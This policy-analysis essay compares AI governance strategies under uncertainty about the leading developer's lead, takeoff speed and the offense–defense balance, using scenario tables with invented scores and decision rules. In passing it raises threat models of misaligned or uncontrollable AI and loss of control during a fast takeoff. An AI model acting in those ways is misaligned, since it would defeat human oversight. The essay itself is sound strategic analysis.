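# Hedging AI strategy when lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance are unknown

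## The three unknowns and the strategies that depend on them

An AI strategy is a broad plan for who builds the most capable AI systems, how fast, and under whose rules. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders all follow one, whether or not they have written it down. They have to choose it without knowing several important facts. Three come up in almost every argument on the subject: how far ahead the leading developer is, how fast AI will improve once it does its own research, and whether powerful AI in many hands helps attackers more than defenders. Each combination of answers is a "world", and a plan that works well in one world can be a disaster in another.

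### Lead

The lead is how far the top AI developer or country is ahead of the next, measured in months of progress. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, which would be a large lead for those competitors. Seven weeks earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, had reported a small one, a performance gap of around 3 percent. Both reports could be right, because a small gap in scores can correspond to a long gap in time. Three percent could represent many months of progress on a test that both sides nearly ace, but might amount to a few weeks on a harder test.

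A developer with a nine-month lead can use some of that time for safety work and still come first, but a two-week lead is too short for that. The lead also affects whether racing makes sense at all. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for racing, anyone who wants to put off regulation until after winning must believe that regulation slows developers enough to matter and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Above all, they must believe that the lead is durable, so that a burst of speed now opens a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.

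Theft could erase the lead very quickly. In a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warns that China could steal a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, while American companies were still building it. The lead also depends partly on the strategy itself. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. China develops some of its AI capability itself and gets some from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The larger the share that comes from the United States, the more an American slowdown would slow China too.

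### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond human ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, gives the scale that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The report also gives Christiano's economic test, which counts a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. That would still be extremely rapid by historical standards, so two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may expect very different things.

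The argument for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop. AI systems that can do AI research build better AI systems, which do the research faster, and years of progress happen in months or weeks. People who expect a gradual takeoff accept the loop but think it starts weakly, with AI speeding up research slightly, then modestly, then a great deal, and with visible effects at each step. Others expect bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas, and think a decade or more could separate fully automated research from superintelligence.

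Takeoff speed affects how much a lead matters. If ten years of progress fit into six months, progress runs at twenty times its old pace. A developer that enters this period three months before its rival will be about five years ahead, measured at the old pace, when the rival enters it. So a lead that would hardly matter in a slow takeoff could be decisive in a fast one. A fast takeoff also leaves governments little time to legislate, and much of it could happen inside company laboratories, where outsiders would see very little.

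Takeoff speed is different from what forecasters call the timeline, the date when AI reaches human level. Human-level AI could arrive soon and then improve gradually.

### Offense–defense balance

The offense–defense balance is whether widely available advanced AI makes large-scale harm easier to cause or easier to prevent. Offense would have the advantage if a small group could use AI to design a pathogen faster than health services could vaccinate a population, and defense would have it if AI found and repaired the flaws in most software before attackers could use them. The term comes from international relations, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings, including the stability of relations between rivals and the amount of damage attacks do. It adds that asking which side AI will help is more useful than asking which side is ahead.

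One reason to fear that offense will have the advantage is that defense usually needs many people to act. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that a whole society has to adopt better cybersecurity, legally and by consent, while a single attacker needs only working technology.

Small shifts in the offense–defense balance can also have large effects. If an intruder must get past ten defenses in a row and has a 50 percent chance at each, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If the chance at each defense rises to 60 percent, about one in 165 succeeds. The defenders could make up for this by adding four more layers, but without them they can withstand only about a sixth as many attacks for the same risk. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model of network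 security, and finds it hard to say which side AI will speed up more. Many attack steps, such as scanning a network, are already automated, and others are slowed by waiting for human victims to act or by limited bandwidth.

Governments can expect the spread of the technology to make people safer if defense has the advantage, but every additional holder is a danger if offense does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because the defenses would have to work in every relevant domain, including against every weapon of mass destruction.

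The three unknowns are correlated. Other variables also matter, above all how hard it is to align powerful AI systems, which means making them reliably do what people intend.

### The strategies and who chooses among them

*Strategic advantage* means getting and using a decisive lead for one country or coalition. In the version Convergence Analysis describes, the United States and its allies nationalize their AI companies, formally or in effect, speed up development, and then use their dominant position to hold off hostile states, terrorists and dangerous AI systems. The obvious weakness of this strategy is that it depends on one project. If that project's AI is misaligned, or the people in charge abuse their power, nobody is left who can correct the problem.

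Under *cooperative development*, many developers keep advancing AI under shared rules while they and others build and spread defenses. Governments require testing and transparency and try to keep the most trustworthy developers in the lead, and many well-aligned systems together protect against the bad ones. In 2024, Convergence Analysis listed Anthropic and Christiano as supporters of this approach and judged it the closest to what Western governments were already doing. The strategy depends on having enough time and on competitors following the rules even when they could gain by breaking them.

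A *moratorium* is an internationally agreed halt or cap on the most capable AI. Governments would enforce it mainly through compute governance, which means monitoring or controlling the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI. The aim is usually to allow more time for alignment research, defenses and better institutions. A moratorium would also delay the benefits of the restricted systems, and the agreement would be hard to reach. Forecasters have lately joined campaigners in supporting a slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

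People do not always stay in one camp. Christiano now wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people need two things to benefit from AI at all: a way of living alongside it that leaves them real agency, and enough stability among rival powers to build one.

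Governments have the widest choice, since they can fund a national project, write rules for companies or negotiate a treaty. But no single government or company can bring about a global moratorium. A company decides how fast to train new models, how well to guard them and what laws to lobby for. A funder decides which research and advocacy to pay for, and can back several strategies at once. Sarma and colleagues note that these actors may choose differently even with identical forecasts, because they differ in what they value, what they can do and how much risk they will accept.

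### Deep uncertainty, and the forecasters of 2026

Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to outcomes. Ordinary risk is more tractable. A gambler who throws two dice knows that a double six has one chance in 36. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn this year, but it has records of a great many houses and will soon find out if it sets its premiums wrongly.

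AI takeoff fits that description, since there are no past cases to count. Sarma and colleagues observe that nobody can yet score forecasters on their predictions of human-level AI, and that even people with the same employer, training and data often disagree widely about timelines and risks. Many individuals still put numbers on their beliefs, but there is no agreed way to tell whose numbers to use.

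Forecasts from 2026 differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at prediction, on when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster forecast was 2047. These dates assume that agreement comes before 2100, to which both groups gave a probability of 80 percent. Without that assumption, a rough calculation puts the experts' even-odds date somewhere in the late 2050s.

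On November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, but in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research will suit AI even better than mathematics does, because companies care whether a training method works and can often do without the theory.

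Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research, agrees with much of this in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, including that models will be superhuman engineers within a few years. Lambert expects this to make experiments far easier to run, but not to make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel (2026) hosted on November 27, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself explosively within three years through better software alone. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of an explosion above 50 percent. They disagree about whether AI researchers can keep finding large improvements with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, or whether the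 gains would soon fizzle out. Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too thin for high confidence that they can keep going.

Some of the spread among the forecasts comes from timing and definitions. The Institute's survey closed on May 11, before the mathematical results that moved Patel and before a November estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues cite that estimate as the largest single reason they now expect an AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. The definitions also differ, since an AI that excels at AI research is not the same as a commercial product that beats professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. But Erdil and Kokotajlo were discussing the same event on the same day, with much the same public evidence, and one still thought it at least two and a half times as likely as the other did.

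### Four ways of planning for it

According to Patel, both men agreed that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right. Planners have several terms for choices that allow for being wrong, and people often confuse them. A town on a river can illustrate all of these terms. Most of its engineers expect the worst flood of the next fifty years to rise about one meter above the banks, but a few expect four.

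A *hedge* is a choice that gives up some gain in the most likely scenario to limit losses in others. The town could make good money by letting developers build on the whole riverside meadow, but it keeps the lower half empty in case of a large flood. The town accepts in advance that if the flood is small, as most of the engineers expect, it will have given up the income from that half for nothing.

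A *robust strategy* does acceptably well in many possible futures, even if it is best in none. The town might move its hospital and power station uphill, raise the ground floors of houses and let the fields flood. A low wall would be cheaper if the water rose one meter, and a huge wall would protect more if it rose four, but this plan would save the town from ruin in either case.

A *no-regret measure* is a step worth taking in every world considered. Clearing the storm drains might qualify, because they clog in ordinary rain and the work pays for itself even if the river never rises. Calling a step "no-regret" is a much stronger claim than calling it a hedge. A mayor who uses the term for the empty meadow hides what the town gives up by keeping it empty. A no-regret measure can also be too small for the problem, as clean drains would be against four meters of water.

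An *adaptive plan* specifies in advance what evidence will lead to a change in the plan and what that change will be. The town builds a low wall now, on foundations wide enough for a higher one, and votes now to raise it if the river passes a certain mark twice within ten years. A promise to "review the situation regularly" would not count, because it specifies neither the evidence nor the response. An adaptive plan may include hedges and no-regret measures, and if it works it will also be robust.

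It works only if the town has time to build after the gauge gives its warning. Sarma and colleagues see the same difficulty with AI. If progress is fast enough, the most consequential decisions may have to be made before the evidence is in, which is why they favor preparing for several scenarios now.

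## Setting strategies against possible worlds

A planner preparing for several scenarios can begin with a table that has a row for each strategy and a column for each world. Governments use such tables for ordinary policy and call the exercise wind tunnelling. *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), a British government template, sets four policy options against four scenarios, and the user marks each cell "robust", "modify" or "will not work".

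The table is useful mainly because an empty cell makes it hard to ignore that a strategy hasn't been considered in some possible world. For example, someone who supports a moratorium has probably thought hard about worlds in which AI is very dangerous, but much less about a world in which defense has the advantage and a halt mostly delays new medicines.

### Building the table

The strategies have to be specific enough to test. "Work with China" is too vague, but a planner can score a treaty that caps the size of training runs and lets inspectors into data centers. The list should also include options that the planner's own circle rarely discusses, so that they get compared with the rest. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, criticizes lifting all restraints, a voluntary moratorium and a government-led monopoly, and proposes a fourth option modeled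 on Cold War deterrence, nonproliferation and containment.

Some planners describe possible worlds by writing a few detailed stories about the future. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, presents five futures meant to be "plausible and stretching". It updates a set the office wrote in 2023, so even official scenarios need replacing within a few years. Other planners use morphological analysis, which means listing the main unknowns and the values each could take, then going through the combinations. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used it to help build five scenarios, including one in which AI capabilities plateau.

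Three unknowns with two values each give eight possible worlds, and a fourth would make sixteen, so planners usually have to drop some. Listing them all first is safer, because then whoever drops a world has to give a reason.

The next step is to judge how each strategy would do in each world. DPMC, the New Zealand prime minister's department, recommends asking what might break the policy in each scenario. The answer should go in the table beside the score so that critics can check the reasoning. If a strategy scores badly because "the rival steals the model", then better security at the leading company should raise that score and every other score that depends on the same concern.

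The planner also has to say what counts as a good result. Convergence Analysis's first priority is to avoid extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing. Its second is to avoid permanent authoritarian rule, and its third is to avoid permanently locking in any values, even decent ones. Another planner might give more weight to curing diseases sooner, and so score a moratorium differently even if they agreed completely about what it would do.

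### The Convergence Analysis comparison

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, published by Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke for Convergence Analysis in December 2024, was an early attempt at a full comparison of strategies. It assesses cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium along two main axes.

One axis is how hard alignment is, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need techniques that are still experimental, such as ways of inspecting a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10 they need fundamentally new ideas, or the problem has no solution. The other axis is the timeline, here the number of years until AI can fully replace a human remote worker. The authors show their preferences as a heat map, a colored grid, which in words comes to roughly this:

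| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is only two or three years away | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with much stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development |

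Cooperative development is the best strategy on long timelines because laws, defenses and alignment research all have time to mature. It isn't viable on very short timelines because the incentives to race or cheat are too strong. Strategic advantage then looks better, provided alignment is not too hard, because one dominant project could keep dangerous systems from spreading. But racing too early, say when AI is fifteen years away, would make AI arrive sooner and worsen relations between the great powers without securing the lead.

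If alignment is very hard, the authors call further progress a "suicide race", since it makes no difference who builds a system that nobody can control. They also lean toward a moratorium if AI arrives around 2027, even if alignment is easy, because society would have almost no time to prepare for misuse.

The paper treats takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance as secondary because both are expected to vary with the main axes. A long timeline usually goes with a slow takeoff. Hard alignment usually gives offense the advantage, because people cannot build reliable defenses with AI they cannot trust.

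Cooperative development works best in a slow takeoff, which gives regulators time to catch up and defenses time to spread, and it works poorly if offense stays far ahead. Strategic advantage suits a fast takeoff, in which a prepared country can pull away from its rivals. It also works better when offense has an edge over defense, provided the edge is large enough to put the leader well ahead but small enough that the leader can still stop the technology from spreading.

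A fast takeoff is the strongest reason to want a moratorium, but it leaves negotiators little time to agree on one. Convergence Analysis thinks governments could still reach agreement by acting early, while the takeoff is slow and the danger is clear but distant, or by reacting together when a fast takeoff suddenly frightens all of them.

The axes capture lead only indirectly, through how quickly AI technology spreads compared with how quickly it improves. If it spreads slowly, wide gaps can open between the top projects, and the pressure to race grows.

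The authors also rank the strategies by how easily advocates could get governments to adopt them. Cooperative development comes first, because in 2024 governments already had reporting requirements, AI safety institutes and international summits to build on. Strategic advantage is second, because the United States was investing in domestic chip production and military AI, and countries have entered arms races many times before. The moratorium comes last, because proposals for one had attracted attention but almost no legislation. It has precedents, such as the bans on biological weapons and human cloning, but the authors think AI differs from those technologies in important ways.

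Finally, they compare how easily a government could change course. From cooperative development it could move to a moratorium by tightening its rules step by step, or it could start a national project. Leaving strategic advantage is much harder, because arms races are difficult to calm and former rivals have little reason to trust the country that started one. A moratorium could give way to cooperative development, but chips may improve during the halt, and when it ends developers could run new algorithms on much faster hardware and advance very suddenly. Moving from a moratorium to strategic advantage seems infeasible to the authors. Their advice for someone who is unsure is to default to cooperative development if circumstances allow. (Private actors can lock themselves in too, for example by founding a frontier AI company.)

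### How much weight the comparison can bear

The colors on the heat map are the authors' judgments, made after reviewing the literature and talking to experts. They didn't derive the colors from an experiment or formal model, and other informed people would color the map differently.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a global halt, made its own comparison five months later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates four scenarios as low, mid or high on four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war, and the lock-in of bad values. A halt is rated low on every danger except lock-in, where it is rated mid. An American national project is rated high on every danger except misuse. Both this paper and *Superintelligence Strategy* favor their authors' own proposals, which is a reason to be somewhat wary of all such tables.

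Even so, MIRI and Convergence Analysis disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about which cell of the heat map the world is in. MIRI's researchers assume that alignment is hard, perhaps needing decades of work, and that dangerous AI could arrive within years. The heat map would also lead someone with those beliefs to a moratorium.

The choice of strategy also depends on which 2026 timeline forecast is used. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert date, 2050, falls in the "over 20 years" column, which favors cooperative development. Patel's date, 2030, is less than five years away, which rules cooperative development out.

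The heat map also assumes that the reader starts out roughly indifferent among the three strategies. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic and makes the assumption to isolate the effect of timelines and alignment. The colors therefore show which strategy those two factors favor, and readers have to combine that with their own initial preferences. Suppose a planner who fears war rates strategic advantage 40 points below cooperative development, and short timelines improve its relative position by 25 points. The heat map shows strategic advantage as the better choice, because from an equal start it would be 25 points ahead, but for this planner it is still 15 points behind.

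The colors also do not show how much better one strategy is than another. A planner who thinks alignment is probably easy cannot simply pick the strategy for the "easy" row, because being wrong about that could be far worse than being too cautious. Weighing the two mistakes requires numerical scores that show how bad each would be.

The advice to default to cooperative development depends on being able to switch strategies easily later, which may be possible only for a while. Cooperative development allows AI technology to spread, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal restatement of its case, notes that controlling chips is promising now because few suppliers make them, but would be much less promising if the supply chain expanded before governments acted. Convergence Analysis itself warns that cooperating with a government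 that negotiates in bad faith could use up the lead needed to switch to strategic advantage later.

### Desirability and feasibility

A table of strategies is hard to use if its scores mix how well each strategy would work with whether anyone could bring it about. A low score for a moratorium might mean that a halt would do harm, or that it would be excellent but China will never sign. A funder who believes a halt would do harm should spend the money elsewhere, while one who believes the obstacle is China's signature might fund research on verification to make signing less risky.

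*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* further divides feasibility into political feasibility, which is whether enough countries would agree to a halt, and technical feasibility, which is whether inspectors and chip controls could enforce it. The paper acknowledges that the political will was lacking in 2025. MIRI therefore recommends that governments start with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring they would need to halt AI later. Governments could build these without agreeing that a halt is necessary.

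Feasibility also depends on who is choosing the strategy. Convergence Analysis ranked the strategies by what the AI governance community could persuade others to do, but an American president could start a national project far more easily than a charity could lobby for one.

The ranking is open to dispute. According to Convergence Analysis, supporters of a moratorium reply that it could build on existing export controls, while cooperative development has to keep many competing developers safe during very rapid change. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three international arrangements, one based on nonproliferation, one on verification and one on an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

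### A worked example with invented numbers

The table below shows scores for four strategies in each of eight worlds, with a row for each world. The scores are made up to show how the methods work and are not evidence about AI.

| World | Takeoff | Lead | Advantage | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Moratorium | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Large | Offense | **70** | 20 | 40 | 40 |
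| 2 | Fast | Large | Defense | **80** | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | Fast | Small | Offense | 10 | 10 | **50** | 25 |
| 4 | Fast | Small | Defense | 30 | 40 | **50** | 40 |
| 5 | Slow | Large | Offense | **50** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | Slow | Large | Defense | 70 | **80** | 40 | 60 |
| 7 | Slow | Small | Offense | 10 | 30 | **60** | 40 |
| 8 | Slow | Small | Defense | 20 | **90** | 30 | 60 |

A score of 0 means catastrophe and 100 means the best outcome anyone could reasonably hope for. Bold marks the best score in each world. The hedge combines better security at AI companies, monitoring of AI development and more capacity to regulate, without fully committing to any of the other three strategies.

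For simplicity, the example gives each of the eight worlds a probability of one in eight. If Convergence Analysis is right about the correlations, an early arrival of AI would make a fast takeoff and an offense advantage likely to occur together, and worlds 1 and 3 would deserve more weight. The example also leaves out alignment difficulty to keep the table small, so each score is an average over easy and hard alignment. Someone who is sure that alignment is very hard should lower most of the scores for strategic advantage.

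Each score assumes that governments have adopted the strategy and carry it out about as well as governments usually do. It does not include the chance that they adopt it. In World 3, for example, the moratorium gets 50, the best score available, because a halt would stop a close race toward technology that favors attackers. But a fast takeoff would leave very little time to negotiate, so governments might be least able to agree on a moratorium in one of the worlds where it would be most useful.

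Strategic advantage gets its highest score, 80, in world 2. A fast takeoff magnifies the lead there, and defenders can cope if some of the technology leaks. The score is below 100 because everything still depends on one project. In world 5 the same strategy scores only 50. The lead is just as large, but a slow takeoff gives rivals years to threaten or sabotage the project, and any leak helps attackers.

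Cooperative development scores 90 in world 8 but 40 in world 4, which differs only in having a faster takeoff. In both worlds, defense has the advantage and no developer is far enough ahead to ignore the rules. But in world 4, AI improves faster than regulators can write the rules and the public can install the defenses.

The moratorium does best in world 7, where it scores 60. Negotiators have time, neither side gives up much of a lead by stopping, and both have reason to fear what attackers could do. It still loses points because either side could cheat and because it delays benefits. Its score falls to 30 in world 8, because the halt holds back technology that would have made people safer.

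The hedge does not score highest in any world. In world 3 it scores 25, half the moratorium's score, because monitoring shows governments that a dangerous race is under way but does not commit them to stopping it. In world 8 it scores 30 points lower than cooperative development. Whether its steadier scores make up for these shortfalls depends on the decision rule.

The comparison can now include feasibility. Suppose the world is number 7, cooperative development is already in place and worth 30, and a campaign for a moratorium, which would be worth 60, has a 30 percent chance of success. If a failed campaign does no harm, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39, so the government should make it. But Convergence Analysis warns that a failed moratorium may be much worse than none, because the most careful developers might slow down while the others carry on. If failure lowers the score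 to 10, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, and the government should stay with cooperative development. The chance of success is the same in both cases, so a planner needs to estimate the effects of failure as well as its likelihood.

### Common mistakes

Planners may be tempted to leave out worlds they dislike, which can make their strategy look safer than it is. If supporters of strategic advantage remove the four worlds with a small lead, their strategy never scores below 50. If supporters of cooperative development remove the worlds in which offense has the advantage, theirs never scores below 40. This can happen without dishonesty, because people easily come to see the worlds in which their plan does badly as far-fetched. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to guard against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. They add that plans for difficult scenarios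 are often useful in easier ones. DPMC lists confirmation bias as a limitation of the exercise. Having each strategy's opponents score it first would partly address this.

People also tend to score a strategy, especially their own, as if everyone will carry it out perfectly. The Convergence paper lists the attractions of each strategy assuming it succeeds, although it also discusses failures. Real regulators might burden careful companies with paperwork and miss the serious dangers. A national project might cut back on safety as its rivals catch up. According to the paper, wartime pressure overrode safety concerns in the Manhattan Project despite institutional safeguards. A planner should assume some cheating when scoring the treaty and some leaks when scoring the national project.

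The most serious mistake is to treat rivals as passive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* assumes that China would notice an American attempt to dominate AI and respond, possibly by threatening war. Convergence Analysis raises the possibility that a nuclear power would attack preemptively if it came to believe that its rival's AI could soon destroy its ability to strike back. Rivals can react to the other strategies too, for instance by signing a moratorium and continuing development in secret.

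A rival's reaction can change which world the planner is in. The example's scores for strategic advantage take threats and sabotage into account, but not the chance that a large lead shrinks. In world 5, the strategy scores 50 and the other three score 40 each. If the race provokes the rival into catching up, world 5 becomes world 7, where strategic advantage scores 10. With an even chance of that happening, the strategy's expected score in world 5 falls to 30, the lowest of the four.

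## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are disputed

In the eight-world example, each strategy beats each of the others in at least one world. To choose a strategy from the table of scores, the planner therefore needs a rule for weighing good results in some worlds against bad results in others.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) divide such choices into two steps. The planner first discards every dominated option, meaning one that some other option at least equals in every world and beats in at least one. Nearly all researchers accept this step. The planner then chooses among the remaining options, which Dominitz and Manski think can be done in reasonable ways but no single best way. None of the four strategies in the example dominates another, so the planner must still choose among all four.

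### Four rules and their results

In the formulas below, u(s, w) is the score of strategy s in world w.

*Expected value* multiplies each score by the probability p(w) of its world and adds up the results. The planner chooses the strategy with the highest total:

EV(s) = Σ p(w) × u(s, w)

Because the example's worlds are equally likely, each strategy's expected value is the average of its scores. Cooperative development's eight scores add up to 360, an average of 45. The hedge averages slightly less, at 44.375.

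Under *maximin*, the planner compares only each strategy's worst score, the minimum of u(s, w) over w, and chooses the strategy for which it is highest. Here that is the moratorium, whose worst score is 30, compared with 25 for the hedge and 10 for each of the other two strategies.

*Minimax regret* compares each score with the best one available in the same world. The regret is

R(s, w) = (best score in world w) − u(s, w)

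and the planner chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. In world 8, for example, cooperative development scores 90 and strategic advantage scores 20, so strategic advantage has a regret of 70. The hedge never has a regret above 30.

*Satisficing* means settling for a result that is good enough. The planner sets a threshold T, counts the worlds in which u(s, w) is at least T, and chooses the strategy with the highest count. At a threshold of 40, the moratorium and the hedge each pass in seven worlds. At 45, each passes in three, because four of its scores are exactly 40. Strategic advantage then has the highest count.

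| Measure | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Moratorium | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 42.5 | **45** | 43.75 | 44.375 |
| Worst score | 10 | 10 | **30** | 25 |
| Largest regret | 70 | 50 | 60 | **30** |
| Worlds scoring at least 40 | 4 | 5 | **7** | **7** |
| Worlds scoring at least 45 | **4** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every strategy comes first in at least one row. A supporter of the moratorium could correctly call it the robust choice because of its worst score, and a supporter of the hedge could correctly say the same because of its regrets. Calling a strategy "robust" therefore does not settle which one to choose until the planner has fixed a rule and, for satisficing, a threshold. It is best to fix these before filling in the scores, since otherwise people can choose whichever rule favors the strategy they already liked.

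Maximin considers only each option's worst score. If the hedge scored 100 in every world but the third, a planner using maximin would still choose the moratorium, because its worst score is 30 and the hedge's is 25. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) points out that when someone doesn't know how informative their evidence is, the worst possibility is that it is worthless, so a person using maximin would ignore it. Minimax regret also counts the loss from ignoring evidence that turns out to be good, which is a serious consideration for anyone who plans to watch AI progress and adjust.

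Minimax regret can give too little weight to disasters. The hedge scores 25 in world 3 and 60 in world 8, but its regret is larger in world 8 because a much better strategy was available there. A planner who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe may think the result in world 3 should count as worse. Satisficing ignores how badly a strategy fails, so strategic advantage can win at a threshold of 45 despite scoring 10 in two worlds.

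### Robust Decision Making

Most real plans depend on many more uncertain quantities than eight worlds can represent. RAND, an American research institute, developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) for such plans around 2000. Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best response. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running this analysis backward, starting with a plan and searching for futures in which it fails.

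The participants first agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties. Analysts then test a plan by running a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each with different assumptions, and use statistics to find the conditions that best separate the plan's failures from its successes. The participants revise the plan to deal with those conditions, run it through the model again, and compare how much each version costs with how many failures it prevents. They can repeat this until they are satisfied.

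In 2007, RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, and it did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

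Most of these failures occurred because three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, a smaller share of it reached the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Costs rose sharply under that combination, but the plan was otherwise fairly safe.

RAND then tested a version in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That alone cut failures to about 30. A long list of immediate improvements would have prevented nearly all of them but would have been harder to carry out. The agency chose the version with regular checks, more recycling and more storage of surplus water. That version failed in 25 cases.

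The same search works on the eight-world table. At a threshold of 40, the hedge fails only in world 3, which combines a fast takeoff, a small lead and an advantage for offense. Suppose adding a draft agreement for an emergency pause raises the hedge's score there from 25 to 40. If its other scores stay the same, the hedge passes the threshold in all eight worlds. It also has the highest expected value (46.25) and the highest worst-case score (40), and it still has the smallest maximum regret. But if preparing the agreement lowers the hedge's score by two points in each of the other seven worlds, its expected value is 44.5, below that of cooperative development, and it misses the threshold in four worlds.

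RDM can also reveal that a dispute depends on one questionable assumption. In 2007, Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured victims. Both agencies had assumed Congress would pay nothing. Lempert and colleagues report that at almost any other level of payment, the guarantee would have saved taxpayers money.

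### The case for robust satisficing

RDM's developers usually recommend *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the strategy that gives acceptable results across the widest range of futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines this advice philosophically. The paper notes that the method has almost no track record, since the policies it informs play out over decades, so for now its appeal depends on whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

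Its main attraction, in their view, is that it avoids relying entirely on one guess about the probabilities. A policy that is best according to the planner's favored probabilities might be terrible according to others that fit the evidence equally well. Several rival rules handle this badly. One, for example, ranks each policy by its lowest expected value across a range of probabilities, so the most pessimistic estimate determines its rank even if the policy looks good on all the moderate ones.

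But Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that robust satisficing may get its appeal from the kind of probabilities it is supposed to avoid. To say that a strategy succeeds in "more" futures, the planner has to decide how much each future counts. In the example, saying that the hedge passes in seven of the eight worlds counts each world equally. A planner would get the same ranking by giving each world a probability of one in eight, scoring every pass as 1 and every failure as 0, and calculating the expected value.

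Counting probability estimates instead of worlds does not obviously help, because the count gives equal weight to equal parts of the disputed range. Suppose a planner will say only that the chance of a fast takeoff is between 20 and 80 percent, and the other unknowns stay at even odds. Cooperative development has an expected value of at least 42 if that chance is 60 percent or less, which covers two-thirds of the range. The hedge has an expected value of at least 42 if the chance is about 71 percent or less, which covers 85 percent of the range, so it looks more robust on this count. However, a planner who considers every value in the range equally likely is committed to a 50 percent chance of a fast takeoff, because that is the average.

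Supporters of robust satisficing can reply that none of the estimates is the "correct" one, and that when evidence is vague, the right attitude is equally vague. On this view, the weights measure how widely the estimates support a strategy, not how likely each estimate is to be true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. Someone who counts worlds cannot give this reply, because exactly one world will turn out to be real.

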